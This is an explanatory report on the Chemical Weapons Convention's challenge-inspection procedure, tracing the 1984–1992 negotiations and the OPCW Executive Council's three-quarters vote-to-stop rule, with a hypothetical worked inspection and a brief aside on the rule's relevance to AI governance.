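# Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Executive Council's power to stop them

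## The treaty, its agency and the right to demand an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they have. It took effect on 29 April 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an agency in The Hague, carries it out. Almost every state is a member. *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, a profile of the agency by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, lists only four states outside the treaty, one of which has signed but not ratified it.

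Any member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can demand a challenge inspection. OPCW inspectors then go at short notice to any place in the other state, even one that state has never declared to the agency. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote, within twelve hours, to stop it.

### The bans and the three organs

Under Article I of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* (OPCW's consolidated text), a member may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, make military preparations to use them, or help anyone else do any of these things. It must also destroy its existing weapons and the plants that made them. Tear gas and other riot control agents remain legal for police work but not as a method of warfare.

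Whether a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon depends mostly on its purpose. It is a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but not in a bomb. This test is called the "general purpose criterion". Ralf Trapp, a chemist who advised during the negotiations and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years, writes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that its advantage is that the ban also covers chemicals nobody has yet made. The drawback is that inspectors often cannot settle a case just by identifying a substance, and have to work out what a plant is for and whether the amounts make sense.

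The highest of the OPCW's three organs is the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote. It normally meets once a year, adopts the budget, elects the Executive Council and appoints the Director-General. It can also suspend a member's rights. In April 2021 it suspended Syria's right to vote in both the Conference and the Council, according to NTI. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

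The Executive Council handles compliance from day to day. Its 41 members are governments and vote as governments. The OPCW lists ten seats for Western Europe and a group of other states that includes the United States, nine each for Africa and Asia, seven for Latin America and the Caribbean, five for Eastern Europe, and one that rotates between Asia and Latin America. Members serve for two years. Under Article VIII of the treaty, 16 seats go, as a rule, to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions. When doubts arise about a state's compliance, the Council consults that state and can ask it to fix the problem by a set date. It can also take the matter to the Conference or, in grave and urgent cases, straight to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

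The Technical Secretariat is the agency's staff, including its inspectors, and is led by the Director-General. They may not take instructions from any government. They establish facts, and the political organs decide how to respond. It is less clear who finally decides that a state has broken the treaty. Trapp recalls that some negotiators wanted each state to judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide. He infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power.

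### Inspections of declared sites, and the gap they leave

Most of the inspectors' work is routine. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them, and every year it must report on civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors then compare these declarations with what they find. At a weapons depot they check the inventory, confirm that the items arrive at the destruction plant and monitor the destruction. At a commercial factory they check the production figures and look for signs of weapons work. Trapp counts more than 7,000 on-site inspections supported by the Secretariat by 2019. According to the NTI profile, the OPCW confirmed in July 2023 that the last stockpile declared by then, in the United States, had been destroyed.

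Routine verification starts from what states report about themselves. A government with a secret nerve-agent plant will not list it, and inspectors who visit only listed sites could miss it even if they carried out every visit perfectly. Routine industry inspections also cover less than the treaty bans. They apply to chemicals named in three schedules and to some plants that make other organic chemicals in large quantities, while the ban covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. Even at listed factories, Trapp explains, inspectors rely mostly on risk assessment and spot checks, because the strict material accounting that nuclear inspectors use does not suit chemistry.

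Syria is the clearest case. It joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, and by the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of what it declared, but President Bashar al-Assad's government went on using chemical weapons. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz 2026, reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire) reports that in May 2026, well over a year after Assad's fall, OPCW inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical munitions that he had hidden from them. Syria began to destroy them in August, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* put the number destroyed that month at 42. The OPCW had verified real destruction a decade earlier, but it could do so only for the weapons that Syria had chosen to declare.

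### Three procedures for a suspicion

The mildest response to a suspicion is a clarification request. One member asks another, directly or through the Executive Council, to explain something that looks wrong, and the other must answer within ten days. For example, if a state notices that its neighbour has bought far more of a nerve-agent ingredient than its pesticide makers could use, it may ask where the rest went. If the answer is poor, the treaty's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* allows it to ask for a further reply, for which the Council may call in a group of experts, and then for a special session of the Council. If 60 days pass without a resolution, or the matter is urgent, it can request a special session of the Conference, which needs the support of a third of the members. A state under suspicion can also ask the Council to help clear up the doubt. The experts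 work from information and data, and the clarification procedure gives no one the right to enter a suspect building without the consent of the state that owns it.

A challenge inspection can cover sites that a state has not declared. For example, if satellite pictures show an undeclared building behind a neighbour's fertiliser works and the neighbour's explanation is unconvincing, a state can name that building and demand that inspectors go there. States should seek clarification first where they can, but they have the right to demand an inspection without it. The inspected state must give access to the site, but under an arrangement known as managed access it may protect secrets unrelated to the suspected violation. This example is invented because no real one is known. Trapp noted in 2019 that no state had ever invoked the procedure, and no request has come to light since, up to December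 2026.

An investigation of alleged use begins with a reported attack. Inspectors go to the area, collect soil, blood and munition fragments, and interview victims and the doctors who treated them. They try to establish whether someone used a chemical weapon, whereas a challenge inspection can concern any breach of the treaty, including secret production or storage. An OPCW mission did this kind of work after the attack of 7 April 2018 on the Syrian town of Douma. According to NTI's summary, it reported in March 2019 that the attackers had used a chemical weapon, likely chlorine. The mission had a different legal basis, however, because the Director-General had set it up by agreement with the Syrian government. Trapp writes that no state had invoked the treaty's own procedure for alleged use by 2019 either.

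A state can start a formal investigation in two ways. It can request one under Article IX, as a type of challenge inspection, or ask for help under Article X as the victim or target of chemical weapons. According to the International Peace Institute (2017), a think tank in New York, an Article IX investigation examines whether a member state used a chemical weapon, while an Article X investigation need not identify anyone as responsible. The Council's role also differs, because Article X gives it no vote to prevent the investigation, which the Director-General must open within 24 hours. The Council votes only after it has a report, when it decides by simple majority whether to send further assistance.

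### Voting to start and voting to stop

A right to send inspectors anywhere is open to abuse. If one state could order an inspection on its own, it could use a pretext to send inspectors into a rival's military laboratories or best chemical firms, to learn secrets or just to embarrass it. Requiring a political body to approve each request would guard against this, but the accused state would probably have allies on that body, alongside governments that would rather not offend it and others that worry about being inspected next. A guilty state with enough support would never be inspected, and one without it would still gain time to remove evidence while the members argued.

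The voting rule largely determines which of these dangers a treaty's members accept. A vote to start, or "green light", means an inspection happens only if enough members vote for it, while a vote to stop, called a "red light" or reverse majority, means it happens unless enough members vote against it.

Suppose a council has five members and any decision takes four votes. A state requests an inspection, which three members favour and two oppose. If the council has to vote to start an inspection, the request fails by one vote. If an inspection proceeds unless the council votes to stop it, this one goes ahead, because its opponents have only two of the four votes they need. It would go ahead even if one supporter changed sides, though a majority would then oppose it.

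| Members for | Members against | Vote to start (needs four for) | Vote to stop (needs four against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Inspection | Inspection |
| 3 | 2 | No inspection | Inspection |
| 2 | 3 | No inspection | Inspection |
| 1 | 4 | No inspection | No inspection |

The difference in the table comes entirely from the high threshold. If three votes out of five were enough and everybody voted, the two rules would always give the same result. They could still differ if members abstained. With one member for, one against and three abstaining, there are too few votes either to start an inspection or to stop one. Abstaining therefore helps the accused state under a vote to start and the requesting state under a vote to stop. Diplomats often have good reasons not to take sides, so this effect may matter as much as the threshold does.

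For most of its business the OPCW's Executive Council uses a vote to start. Under Article VIII, a decision on a matter of substance needs two-thirds of all the members, which means 28 of 41, and a question of procedure needs a simple majority of all of them, or 21. Because the count covers the whole membership, an abstention or an empty chair has the same effect as a vote against, and 14 members can block a decision of substance without opposing it openly. (The Conference, by contrast, counts only members present and voting.)

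In practice the Council has generally sought consensus, as the OPCW acknowledges. Trapp traces this habit to the early years. The commission that prepared for the agency had left more than 60 issues unresolved, and Russia, Iran and Pakistan were not yet members. Deciding by vote might have made it harder to bring those countries in. The habit lasted about 15 years and kept broad support for the agency, but the Council put off or avoided decisions it could not agree on. Agreement became even harder after the chemical attacks in Syria. In late 2017 the Council considered two incompatible draft decisions on who was to blame, one from Russia and Iran and the other from a group that included the United States, and could not agree on a common position.

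A request to inspect a named state would be unlikely to succeed in such a body if it needed 28 votes in favour, and even less likely if it needed consensus. The treaty lets the Council vote partly so that it can act promptly. Trapp cites a legal commentary in which Walter Krutzsch and Treasa Dunworth argue that suspected violations call for quick decisions, which an insistence on consensus could easily block. For challenge inspections the negotiators went further. Instead of requiring the requesting state to assemble a majority, they required opponents to win the votes of three-quarters of all the members to stop the inspection.

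No state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, even after confirmed chemical attacks and open accusations between members. This is hard to explain, because the rules heavily favour the state making the request. How well would the same voting rule serve an international agency for artificial intelligence, whose inspectors might have to look for an undeclared data centre much as the OPCW's might have to look for an undeclared plant?

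## 1984 to 1992: how negotiators settled on a vote to stop

The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva with 39 member states, worked out the voting rule for challenge inspections. According to its *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), the Conference and its predecessors had discussed a complete ban on chemical weapons since 1961 and had negotiated one under a formal mandate since 1983. The negotiators meant to adopt the treaty by consensus, so a single government could hold it up. At first they mainly disagreed about whether a state could refuse a challenge inspection. A council vote became a pressing issue in 1990, when China asked for one, and the negotiators settled the matter in the summer of 1992.

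### The American draft of 1984

In February 1984, the United Kingdom's *Verification and Compliance* argued that regular visits to declared plants would not necessarily reveal a violation, so the treaty also needed challenge inspections to deal with suspected breaches. These would add to routine inspections but could not replace them.

On 18 April 1984 the American vice-president, George Bush, presented a complete draft treaty, CD/500, in Geneva. Its "open invitation" provision would have required every member to open military sites to international inspectors at short notice, with no right to refuse. The United States and the Soviet Union did not begin even routine on-site inspections of each other's forces until mid-1988, under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

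Soviet commentators called the American draft a ploy to prevent progress. The Soviet Union's *Proposal concerning the content of the provision of the future convention* (1984) dealt with how a state should consider a request to inspect its territory. This implies that the state would have a decision to make, which the American draft did not allow.

The two sides were no closer in July 1986, when Timothy Renton, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that challenge inspection remained a serious obstacle. In his answer, recorded in Hansard (1986), he praised the American draft as a standard for how strict the rules should be, but said that the Soviet Union had refused to negotiate on it. On 15 July he had presented a new British paper, CD/715, to try to find a way forward. In September 1991 the GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, still described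 the American proposal of 1984 as the basis of the draft treaty.

### Trial inspections at secret sites

Every military power objected that inspections could expose secrets. Graham Cooper, technical adviser to the British delegation, listed sites that a foreign government might ask to inspect, such as a nuclear missile assembly plant, a communications facility and a military command complex. Even if a site's existence was secret, a government could not plausibly deny it once another state had asked to inspect the site. Britain tested the problem by holding six practice inspections on its own territory, which Cooper described in *Inspections on Request* (1990).

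The early inspections went badly. The hosts granted access little by little, and inspectors who had struggled to get into a building sometimes found it empty. This made them more suspicious, and they demanded more access. The British then tried letting the inspectors choose where to look. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts offered entry to any 20 per cent of the visible bunkers. After the inspectors chose, staff went in to cover sensitive features, and others checked that the staff carried nothing out. At a site that made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one building into about forty zones and let the inspectors choose up to a fifth of them.

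Cooper concluded that the method practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building, because the hosts could not predict which zones the inspectors would choose. That conclusion is too strong. If a state hid weapons in one of forty zones and the inspectors chose eight at random, they would miss the weapons four times in five. If it hid weapons in five zones, they would still miss all of them about three times in ten. The method makes cheating risky, especially on a large scale, but it does not prove that a site is free of chemical weapons. It did show that a state could admit inspectors to a nuclear weapons site without revealing how many weapons were there or how they worked.

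This mattered for the later argument about voting because a government that can protect its secrets after inspectors arrive has less need of a council to keep them away. Britain drew that conclusion, and in 1990 one of its ministers told the Geneva conference that it could grant access to any site in the United Kingdom.

Other countries also ran trials. France held one at an army ammunition depot in June 1990. In April 1991 Poland inspected two Soviet military facilities on its territory and presented the results jointly with the Soviet Union (Conference on Disarmament, 1991). The Soviet position had changed considerably since 1984. By 1990 the Soviet Union appeared to share the British view on access and had reached a preliminary agreement with the United States to hold two trial challenge inspections.

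### China asks for a council decision

The Soviet Union now seemed willing, so an agreement looked possible. In 1990 the Swedish chairman of the chemical weapons talks, Ambassador Hyltenius, proposed a complete text for the article on inspections. The delegates also agreed on a gentler name, "inspection on request". Johan Molander, the deputy head of Sweden's delegation, described that year's talks in *The Chemical Weapons Negotiations at a Critical Juncture* (1990), which was published alongside Cooper's article.

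Many non-aligned countries, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, were more willing to accept mandatory inspections than the Swedes had expected. Their condition was that the new agency's staff, rather than observers from the requesting state, carry out the inspection and that the agency's Executive Council assess the results. This gave the Council a role after the inspection but no say in whether it took place.

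China went further and proposed limiting inspections to places "relevant to the compliance with and implementation of the Convention". It also wanted the agency to examine each request and decide whether to inspect, an arrangement this report calls a vote to start. Molander presumed that the Executive Council would make this decision.

Molander had three objections. A political body would take considerable time to decide, if it could decide at all, and the accused state could use that time to clear out the site. The Council would also have no independent information to judge whether a site was relevant. Its members would therefore fall back on politics, and since "some States are less popular than others", the same evidence might lead to an inspection in one country but not another.

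His second objection also applies to a vote to stop. A council that cannot tell whether a site is relevant will find it just as hard to tell whether a request is abusive, especially if it has only hours to decide. But when members are unsure or abstain, an inspection that needs a vote to start is less likely to happen, while one that needs a vote to stop is more likely to go ahead. The choice therefore depends on whether a government is more afraid of missing a violation or of admitting inspectors for no good reason.

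Governments that wanted requests to require the Council's approval had a serious case, since a request might be an attempt to intimidate an innocent state or a "fishing expedition" for secrets. The explanatory note records that some delegations wanted protection against frivolous requests and excessive use of the right to request inspections, and that some saw an observer from the requesting state as infringing their sovereignty. In August 1990, Pakistan had voiced a related fear that a separate plan for extra inspections of the chemical industry would politicise the agency's staff by letting them start "disguised challenge inspections".

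Molander called China's hesitations "natural and legitimate", although he thought the convention would fail without mandatory inspections. He also reported that no country spoke in favour of the substance of the Chinese proposal, though some backed China on how the draft should record it. His account may understate the proposal's support, because by June 1992, according to the explanatory note, a group of delegations wanted the Council to decide on each request by a two-thirds majority. The note does not name them, so China is the only government these accounts identify with the demand.

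### Washington hesitates

The United States, which had first proposed mandatory inspections, also held up agreement in 1990. Its delegates took no firm position all year and told the others that Washington was reviewing its policy. Western governments grew worried that the review was moving towards a right to refuse inspections. Molander joked that the United States was "not taking yes for an answer". He writes that many delegates took the British minister's promise of access to every site as a message to the Americans, and he suspected that China had read American silence as tacit support.

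The silence ended on 15 July 1991, when the United States submitted its proposals for a challenge inspection regime during an extra session under the Soviet chairman Serguei Batsanov. Britain, Japan and Australia co-sponsored them, according to Hansard (1991). By October Batsanov had summarised his own consultations in a four-page paper, the Conference on Disarmament's *Article 9, Procedure for challenge inspections* (1991), as a basis for further work.

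The delegations still disagreed widely. The explanatory note lists demands that a state have a few hours, 72 hours or 144 hours to prepare before giving access, and it mentions an idea of six months. Some delegations wanted inspectors to go almost anywhere within a site. Others would have let a state, in exceptional cases, offer only a flight over the site.

### Iraq's false declarations

While the diplomats argued, inspectors in Iraq were dealing with false declarations. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check. *Iraqi CBW Armament and the UN Special Commission*, an article by the editors of a bulletin on the chemical weapons talks, described the first results that September. Iraq's declaration of 18 April had left out some of its chemical agents and some of its sites. UNSCOM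 told Iraq it did not believe the list, and Iraq supplied a longer one on 16 May.

The biological case was worse. Iraq had declared that it had no biological weapons, but when inspectors arrived at Salman Pak, near Baghdad, in early August, officials admitted that weapons-related work had taken place there until the previous autumn. *Iraqi CBW Armament and the UN Special Commission* (1991) reports that the team concluded there had been a high-level decision to deny the programme and remove the evidence from the site. Officials showed the inspectors the crushed remains of a test chamber on a rubbish dump.

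Both sides of the argument in Geneva could have used UNSCOM's experience in Iraq. Iraq had lied about what it had and cleared a building before inspectors came, as Molander had feared a state would do while a council deliberated. But UNSCOM worked in a defeated country under orders from the Security Council, so its experience was little guide to what governments would accept from each other in a voluntary treaty. It was also unclear whether inspectors deserved credit for discovering the missing chemical weapons, because Iraq maintained that its own second list had revealed them.

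The war's link to the voting rule is weaker than the timing suggests. The war made a global ban seem more urgent, and according to the explanatory note, the talks had a "real sense of urgency" from 1991. The bulletin's editors thought that much in chemical and biological disarmament would depend on what Iraq turned out to have done and how the world responded. But Iraq is not among the reasons the note gives for the challenge inspection rules.

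### The drafts of 1992

The Conference on Disarmament gave itself until the end of 1992 to finish the negotiations. According to its records, it appointed a German ambassador, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, to chair them in January. He held consultations on challenge inspections and on the size, composition and voting of the Executive Council. These subjects were connected because a government's view of a council veto depended partly on how many friendly governments would sit on the council. At the start of the year most delegations wanted about 30 members. By June the number had risen to 40, which was the only way to satisfy both every region and the countries with large chemical industries.

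The delegations then asked von Wagner to put the results into a chairman's draft. Most of it recorded what they had already agreed. Where they could not agree, including on some details of challenge inspections, he proposed solutions himself. In his note of 26 June explaining the draft, he described three positions on the Council's role before an inspection. The table compares them with the rule in the draft, for a council of 40. The figure for a vote to start an inspection assumes that the required two-thirds meant two-thirds of all members.

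| Rule | Who supported it | When the inspection would go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No Council role beforehand | Delegations that stressed the right to request | Whenever a state requests it |
| Two-thirds vote to start | One group of delegations | If 27 members vote for it |
| Consensus to stop | Other delegations | If even one member refuses to stop it |
| Three-quarters vote to stop | The chairman's draft | If 11 members do not vote against it |

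The chairman's compromise was much closer to a consensus rule than to requiring a vote to start an inspection. If the Council had to approve each inspection, 14 members could prevent one by withholding their votes, whereas under the chairman's draft 30 members would have to vote against it.

The rule appears in Article IX of the 22 June version of the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992). The requesting state would send its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General would check that it was complete, help the state correct it if necessary, and begin preparations. Meanwhile the Council could follow the case, but its deliberations "shall not delay the inspection process". It could prevent the inspection only by a vote of three-quarters of all its members within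 12 hours, and only if they considered the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention.

Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state could vote. Because the threshold was a share of all members, excluding them made it harder to reach. If both states had seats, opponents would need 30 votes from the other 38 members, so the inspection would go ahead if nine abstained.

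Under the same article, the Council had even less power over a clarification request, which it had to pass on within 24 hours and could not vote to refuse. Article X already limited the Council to a vote on assistance after it received an investigation's report.

On 10 August, the Conference on Disarmament (1992) issued a second revision that left these powers unchanged, including the required majority, the grounds for stopping an inspection and the exclusion of the two states concerned. It moved the vote from paragraph 18 to paragraph 17 and changed "within 12 hours" to "not later than 12 hours".

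### Why three-quarters, and why twelve hours

The chairman reasoned that the high majority and the short list of grounds protected a sovereign state's right to request an inspection. He thought the possibility of a vote protected the inspected state "effectively" against requests that were plainly frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty.

The first claim is more convincing than the second. To stop an inspection, 30 governments would have to agree within half a day, many of them after consulting their capitals. They might do so if the request were absurd, such as one to search a site for something unrelated to chemicals, but they would be much less likely to stop a spying mission with a plausible pretext, which was what the cautious governments feared most. Von Wagner also wanted every delegation to accept the compromise, so he had reason to present it as a gain for both sides.

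The explanatory note gives no reason for setting the deadline at 12 hours rather than 24, but 12 hours fits another rule in the draft. The Director-General had to pass the request to the inspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors were due to arrive, so the Council's time would run out by the time they reached the country. A longer deadline would have forced the inspectors either to wait, giving the state more time to hide things, or to set out without knowing whether the Council would call them back.

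Under the note, the requesting state may also withhold the exact location until 12 hours before the planned arrival, to shorten the warning and strengthen deterrence. A state that filed its request more than a day ahead could therefore wait until the Council's deadline had passed before naming the location. Members would have to decide whether the request was abusive without knowing exactly where the inspectors were going.

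### What each side gained and gave up

Supporters of strict inspections won the main point, since a request would lead to an inspection unless an overwhelming majority objected. They also defeated the quotas that some delegations had wanted to limit the number of inspections. Opponents of quotas argued that a fixed allowance would make an exceptional measure look normal. Under the draft, the Director-General could turn to the Council if the staff received more requests than they could handle.

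In return, these governments accepted much less access and speed than they had wanted. According to the explanatory note, the inspected state had up to 48 hours to prepare in a normal case, and up to 120 hours if it could not give the requested access sooner for reasons unrelated to the treaty. The longer period was only a day short of the 144 hours the third group had asked for. The state could also protect secrets through managed access, although it had to let at least individual inspectors into certain parts of the site and make every reasonable effort to show it was complying. The requesting state could send an observer only if the inspected state agreed, but a refusal would go into the final report.

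The governments that had wanted the Council to approve requests thus did not get that requirement, but other provisions gave them most of their protection. They could keep inspectors away from particular rooms and papers, though they could rarely keep them out of the country. The Council would also review each inspection afterwards and consider whether the requesting state had abused its right. If it had, the Council could examine whether that state should pay part of the cost. This might discourage harassment, but it would not help a state whose secrets had already been exposed.

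The negotiators had made an inspection very hard to stop, but they left open what would follow if it found something. Some delegations wanted the Council to end its review with a formal decision, while others opposed one. As a compromise, the draft required the Council to address any concerns about whether a violation had occurred, and to take measures if it concluded that more action was necessary, but not to rule on guilt or innocence. The reason given in the explanatory note is that a formal decision could be "misused as a verdict in the public domain".

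The Conference concluded the convention on 3 September 1992, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994). The final text kept the three-quarters majority and the 12-hour deadline, but the Council had gained a 41st seat, so stopping an inspection now took 31 votes instead of 30.

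## 1993: the request, the vote to stop and the inspection

The treaty opened for signature on 13 January 1993, and its rules set out a challenge inspection almost hour by hour. Article IX covers the right to request one, the Council's vote and the review afterwards. *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, in the treaty's verification annex, covers the inspectors' work on the ground. Because no government has used these rules, an invented case is the simplest way to show how they work together.

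Suppose a country called Arden has satellite pictures of an undeclared building behind a fertiliser works in neighbouring Belmar. Arden suspects that Belmar makes nerve agent there, and Belmar's explanations have not convinced it. Both countries belong to the treaty and sit on the Executive Council. Arden files its request at 08:00 on a Monday, and the inspectors land in Belmar at 20:00 on Tuesday. The timetable below assumes that Arden names the site as late as it can and that Belmar uses all the time the rules give it.

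| When | What happens | Limit in the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:00 | Arden sends its request to the Council and the Director-General | None |
| Monday 09:00 | The Director-General acknowledges it | Within 1 hour |
| Monday 20:00 | The Council's power to stop the inspection ends | 12 hours after it receives the request |
| Tuesday 08:00 | Belmar and the Council learn the exact location | At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive |
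| Tuesday 20:00 | The inspectors land | As soon as possible |
| Wednesday 08:00 | Belmar starts to record vehicles leaving the site | 12 hours after landing |
| Wednesday 20:00 | Belmar accepts Arden's boundary for the site or proposes another | 24 hours after landing |
| Thursday 08:00 | The inspectors reach the edge of the site | 36 hours after landing |
| Sunday 08:00 | Belmar gives access inside the boundary | 108 hours after landing |
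| Wednesday 20:00 | The inspection ends | 84 hours, unless Belmar agrees to more |

### What Arden has to send

Only a government can start a challenge inspection. The OPCW's staff cannot open an investigation themselves, as the Director-General reminded the Council in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). Arden may ask beforehand whether the inspectors are free to leave at once. The Council also monitors the staff's readiness to carry out a challenge inspection, and its July 2025 agenda included a report on it (OPCW, 2025).

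In its request, Arden must give the country it wants inspectors to visit, the airport or border crossing where they will enter, and the size and type of the site. It must also explain its suspicion and name the observer it would like to send with them.

Explaining the suspicion takes the most work. Arden has to specify which provisions of the treaty it thinks Belmar has broken, describe the nature and circumstances of the possible violation, and supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern. The treaty sets no standard of proof. Masahiko Asada, a Japanese scholar of international law, argues in *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) that the evidence a state needs depends largely on the Council's voting rule. Arden would have to persuade the doubters if it needed a majority to approve the inspection. But its opponents need a majority to stop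 it, so Arden needs only enough evidence to keep the request from looking frivolous or abusive.

*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a similar invented case, which 28 experts had discussed at a workshop in Washington. In it, the United States acts on a doctor's second-hand account of a plant making "gas warfare agents", an intercepted telephone call about missing chemicals, and infrared images of unusual activity at night. Its request lists the articles that the other state has supposedly broken but includes none of this intelligence. A real request that left out such evidence might not satisfy the duty to supply all appropriate information, and it would give the accused state's friends an easy argument against the inspection.

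The Director-General checks only whether the request is complete. If Arden has given no grounds for its suspicion, the Director-General can point that out, but cannot reject the request for having unconvincing grounds. Once the request is complete, the staff start preparing, whether or not the Council has met.

Arden can request an inspection almost anywhere. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the right extends to every location on another member's territory and to places elsewhere under its "jurisdiction or control", such as military bases abroad. Asada points out that Cuba could therefore request an inspection of the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, and that the United States would have to accept it. He also finds that if Belmar had a base in a country outside the treaty, that country could keep the inspectors out, and Belmar would only have to show that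 it had taken all necessary measures to get them in. This gap is now small because few states remain outside the treaty.

### Naming the site later

Arden can leave the exact location out of its request, as long as Belmar learns it at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due. When Arden names the site, it should supply a diagram with coordinates, to the nearest second if possible, which identifies a point to within about 30 metres. It should also draw the boundary of the area it wants the inspectors to see, which the treaty calls the requested perimeter. This perimeter must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If it breaks either rule, the inspectors redraw it.

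Holding back the location shortens Belmar's warning, though by less than the 12-hour rule suggests. Arden has to present the request to the Council on Monday morning, and Belmar sits on the Council. Belmar therefore knows a day and a half before the inspectors land that they are coming, and what size and type of site they will inspect. If it has only one secret plant, it can start clearing that plant immediately. Naming the site late is most useful against a state with several hiding places. If the accused state had no seat on the Council, a friendly government that did would probably tell it about the request before the official notice arrived.

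### Twelve hours in the Council

The Council's 12 hours start when it receives the request. The OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997) require it to meet within that time and waive the usual three days' notice. In Tucker's scenario, the request reaches the Director-General at 7:45 a.m., the Council's chairman announces a meeting at 8:30, and the members convene at 1 p.m. They first hear from the Director-General, the head of the verification division and the leader of the inspection team. Opponents have only until 7:45 p.m. to find the votes to stop the inspection.

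The members may stop the inspection only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Article IX does not define "frivolous" or "abusive". A request based only on an anonymous rumour might count as frivolous, and one that Arden filed to get a look at Belmar's new missile might count as abusive. A request to search for an undeclared nuclear reactor would be clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Neither weak evidence nor the fear that an inspection would make a crisis worse is one of the grounds.

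Asada expects the grounds to shape the debate. Members would have to discuss what is wrong with the request, and stopping the inspection would be hard to defend without a persuasive argument that the request was frivolous or abusive. This depends on governments taking the grounds seriously. Article IX provides no appeal against the Council's decision, so if enough members called a serious request abusive, the staff would have to stop preparing and take no further action on it. Arden could still file another request, because the treaty sets no limit on their number.

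Delay helps Arden here, whereas it usually helps the side that wants nothing to happen. A simple majority of the Council could adjourn the debate, but that would not move the deadline. If a proposal to stop the inspection failed, the Council would need a two-thirds majority just to reconsider it. Members also cannot change the agenda of such a meeting, although they can at most others. The debate is not allowed to slow the inspection down, so the staff keep choosing inspectors and booking flights while it continues.

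### Counting to 31

Three-quarters of 41 is 30.75, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Arden and Belmar may not take part in the decision, which leaves 39 governments that can vote. If nine of them do not vote to stop the inspection, there are at most 30 votes against it and it goes ahead. If only one of the two countries had a seat, ten governments would have to withhold their votes, and if neither did, eleven would.

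These governments do not have to agree with Arden or even attend the meeting, because abstentions and absences work in its favour, as Asada notes. The table compares this rule with one that would require the Council's ordinary majority of 28 votes to start an inspection. It assumes that Arden and Belmar could not take part in the vote under either rule.

| Oppose the inspection | Support it | Abstain or absent | Vote to stop (31 against) | Vote to start (28 in favour) |
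|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 8 | 0 | No inspection | No inspection |
| 30 | 0 | 9 | Inspection | No inspection |
| 5 | 27 | 7 | Inspection | No inspection |
| 11 | 28 | 0 | Inspection | Inspection |

In the second row, thirty governments vote to stop the inspection and none votes to let it go ahead, but it still takes place. In the third row, supporters of the inspection outnumber opponents by more than five to one, but a vote to start it would fail because seven governments abstain.

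Article IX requires three-quarters of "all its members" and excludes the two countries from the decision, but it does not specify whether they still count towards the total. Asada takes the phrase to mean the full membership, and Trapp reads the Council's majorities the same way. The OPCW's rules of procedure repeat the treaty's wording without making an exception. If the two countries were not counted, three-quarters of the remaining 39 would be 30 votes instead of 31, and it would take ten governments instead of nine to prevent the Council from stopping the inspection.

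Unpaid contributions could also affect the result. A member that owes the OPCW two full years of contributions loses its vote in the Council unless the Conference makes an exception. It still appears to count towards the 41, however, because it remains a member. If so, its missing vote would help Arden just as an abstention would.

The division of seats among regions would make it hard to collect 31 votes. The Western group has ten seats, which leaves exactly 31 for all the other regions together. Those 31 members could stop an inspection without Western votes only if every one of them voted against it. If the accused state held one of those 31 seats, it could not vote, and the rest would be one vote short. Western governments would also struggle to stop an inspection if a country in Africa or Asia asked to inspect an American factory, because the nine other Western members would need at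 least 22 votes from elsewhere.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2021), a Washington think tank that presses for a firm American line, analysed voting by the OPCW's 193 members and classed 38 as frequent abstainers. FDD complained that abstentions made the Council's two-thirds majority harder to reach, but in a vote to stop an inspection, abstentions would help the country that requested it. The figure covers the whole membership, though, not just the 41 governments on the Council at any one time, and a government that abstains on Syria might not abstain on an inspection of its neighbour.

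Asada concludes that an inspection would go ahead "almost automatically" once a state had asked for it. The voting rule supports him, because 31 of the Council's 41 members would have to vote to stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request. That many could oppose an absurd request, but they would have little time to organize.

### From the airport to the fence

The Director-General picks the team from inspectors specially designated for this work, and nobody from Arden or Belmar may serve on it. The treaty requires the team to arrive in the minimum time possible, which may depend on the flights available. In Tucker's scenario, the agency wants to send 30 people to a country with two daily flights, each with ten free seats, so the full team would need two days to get there.

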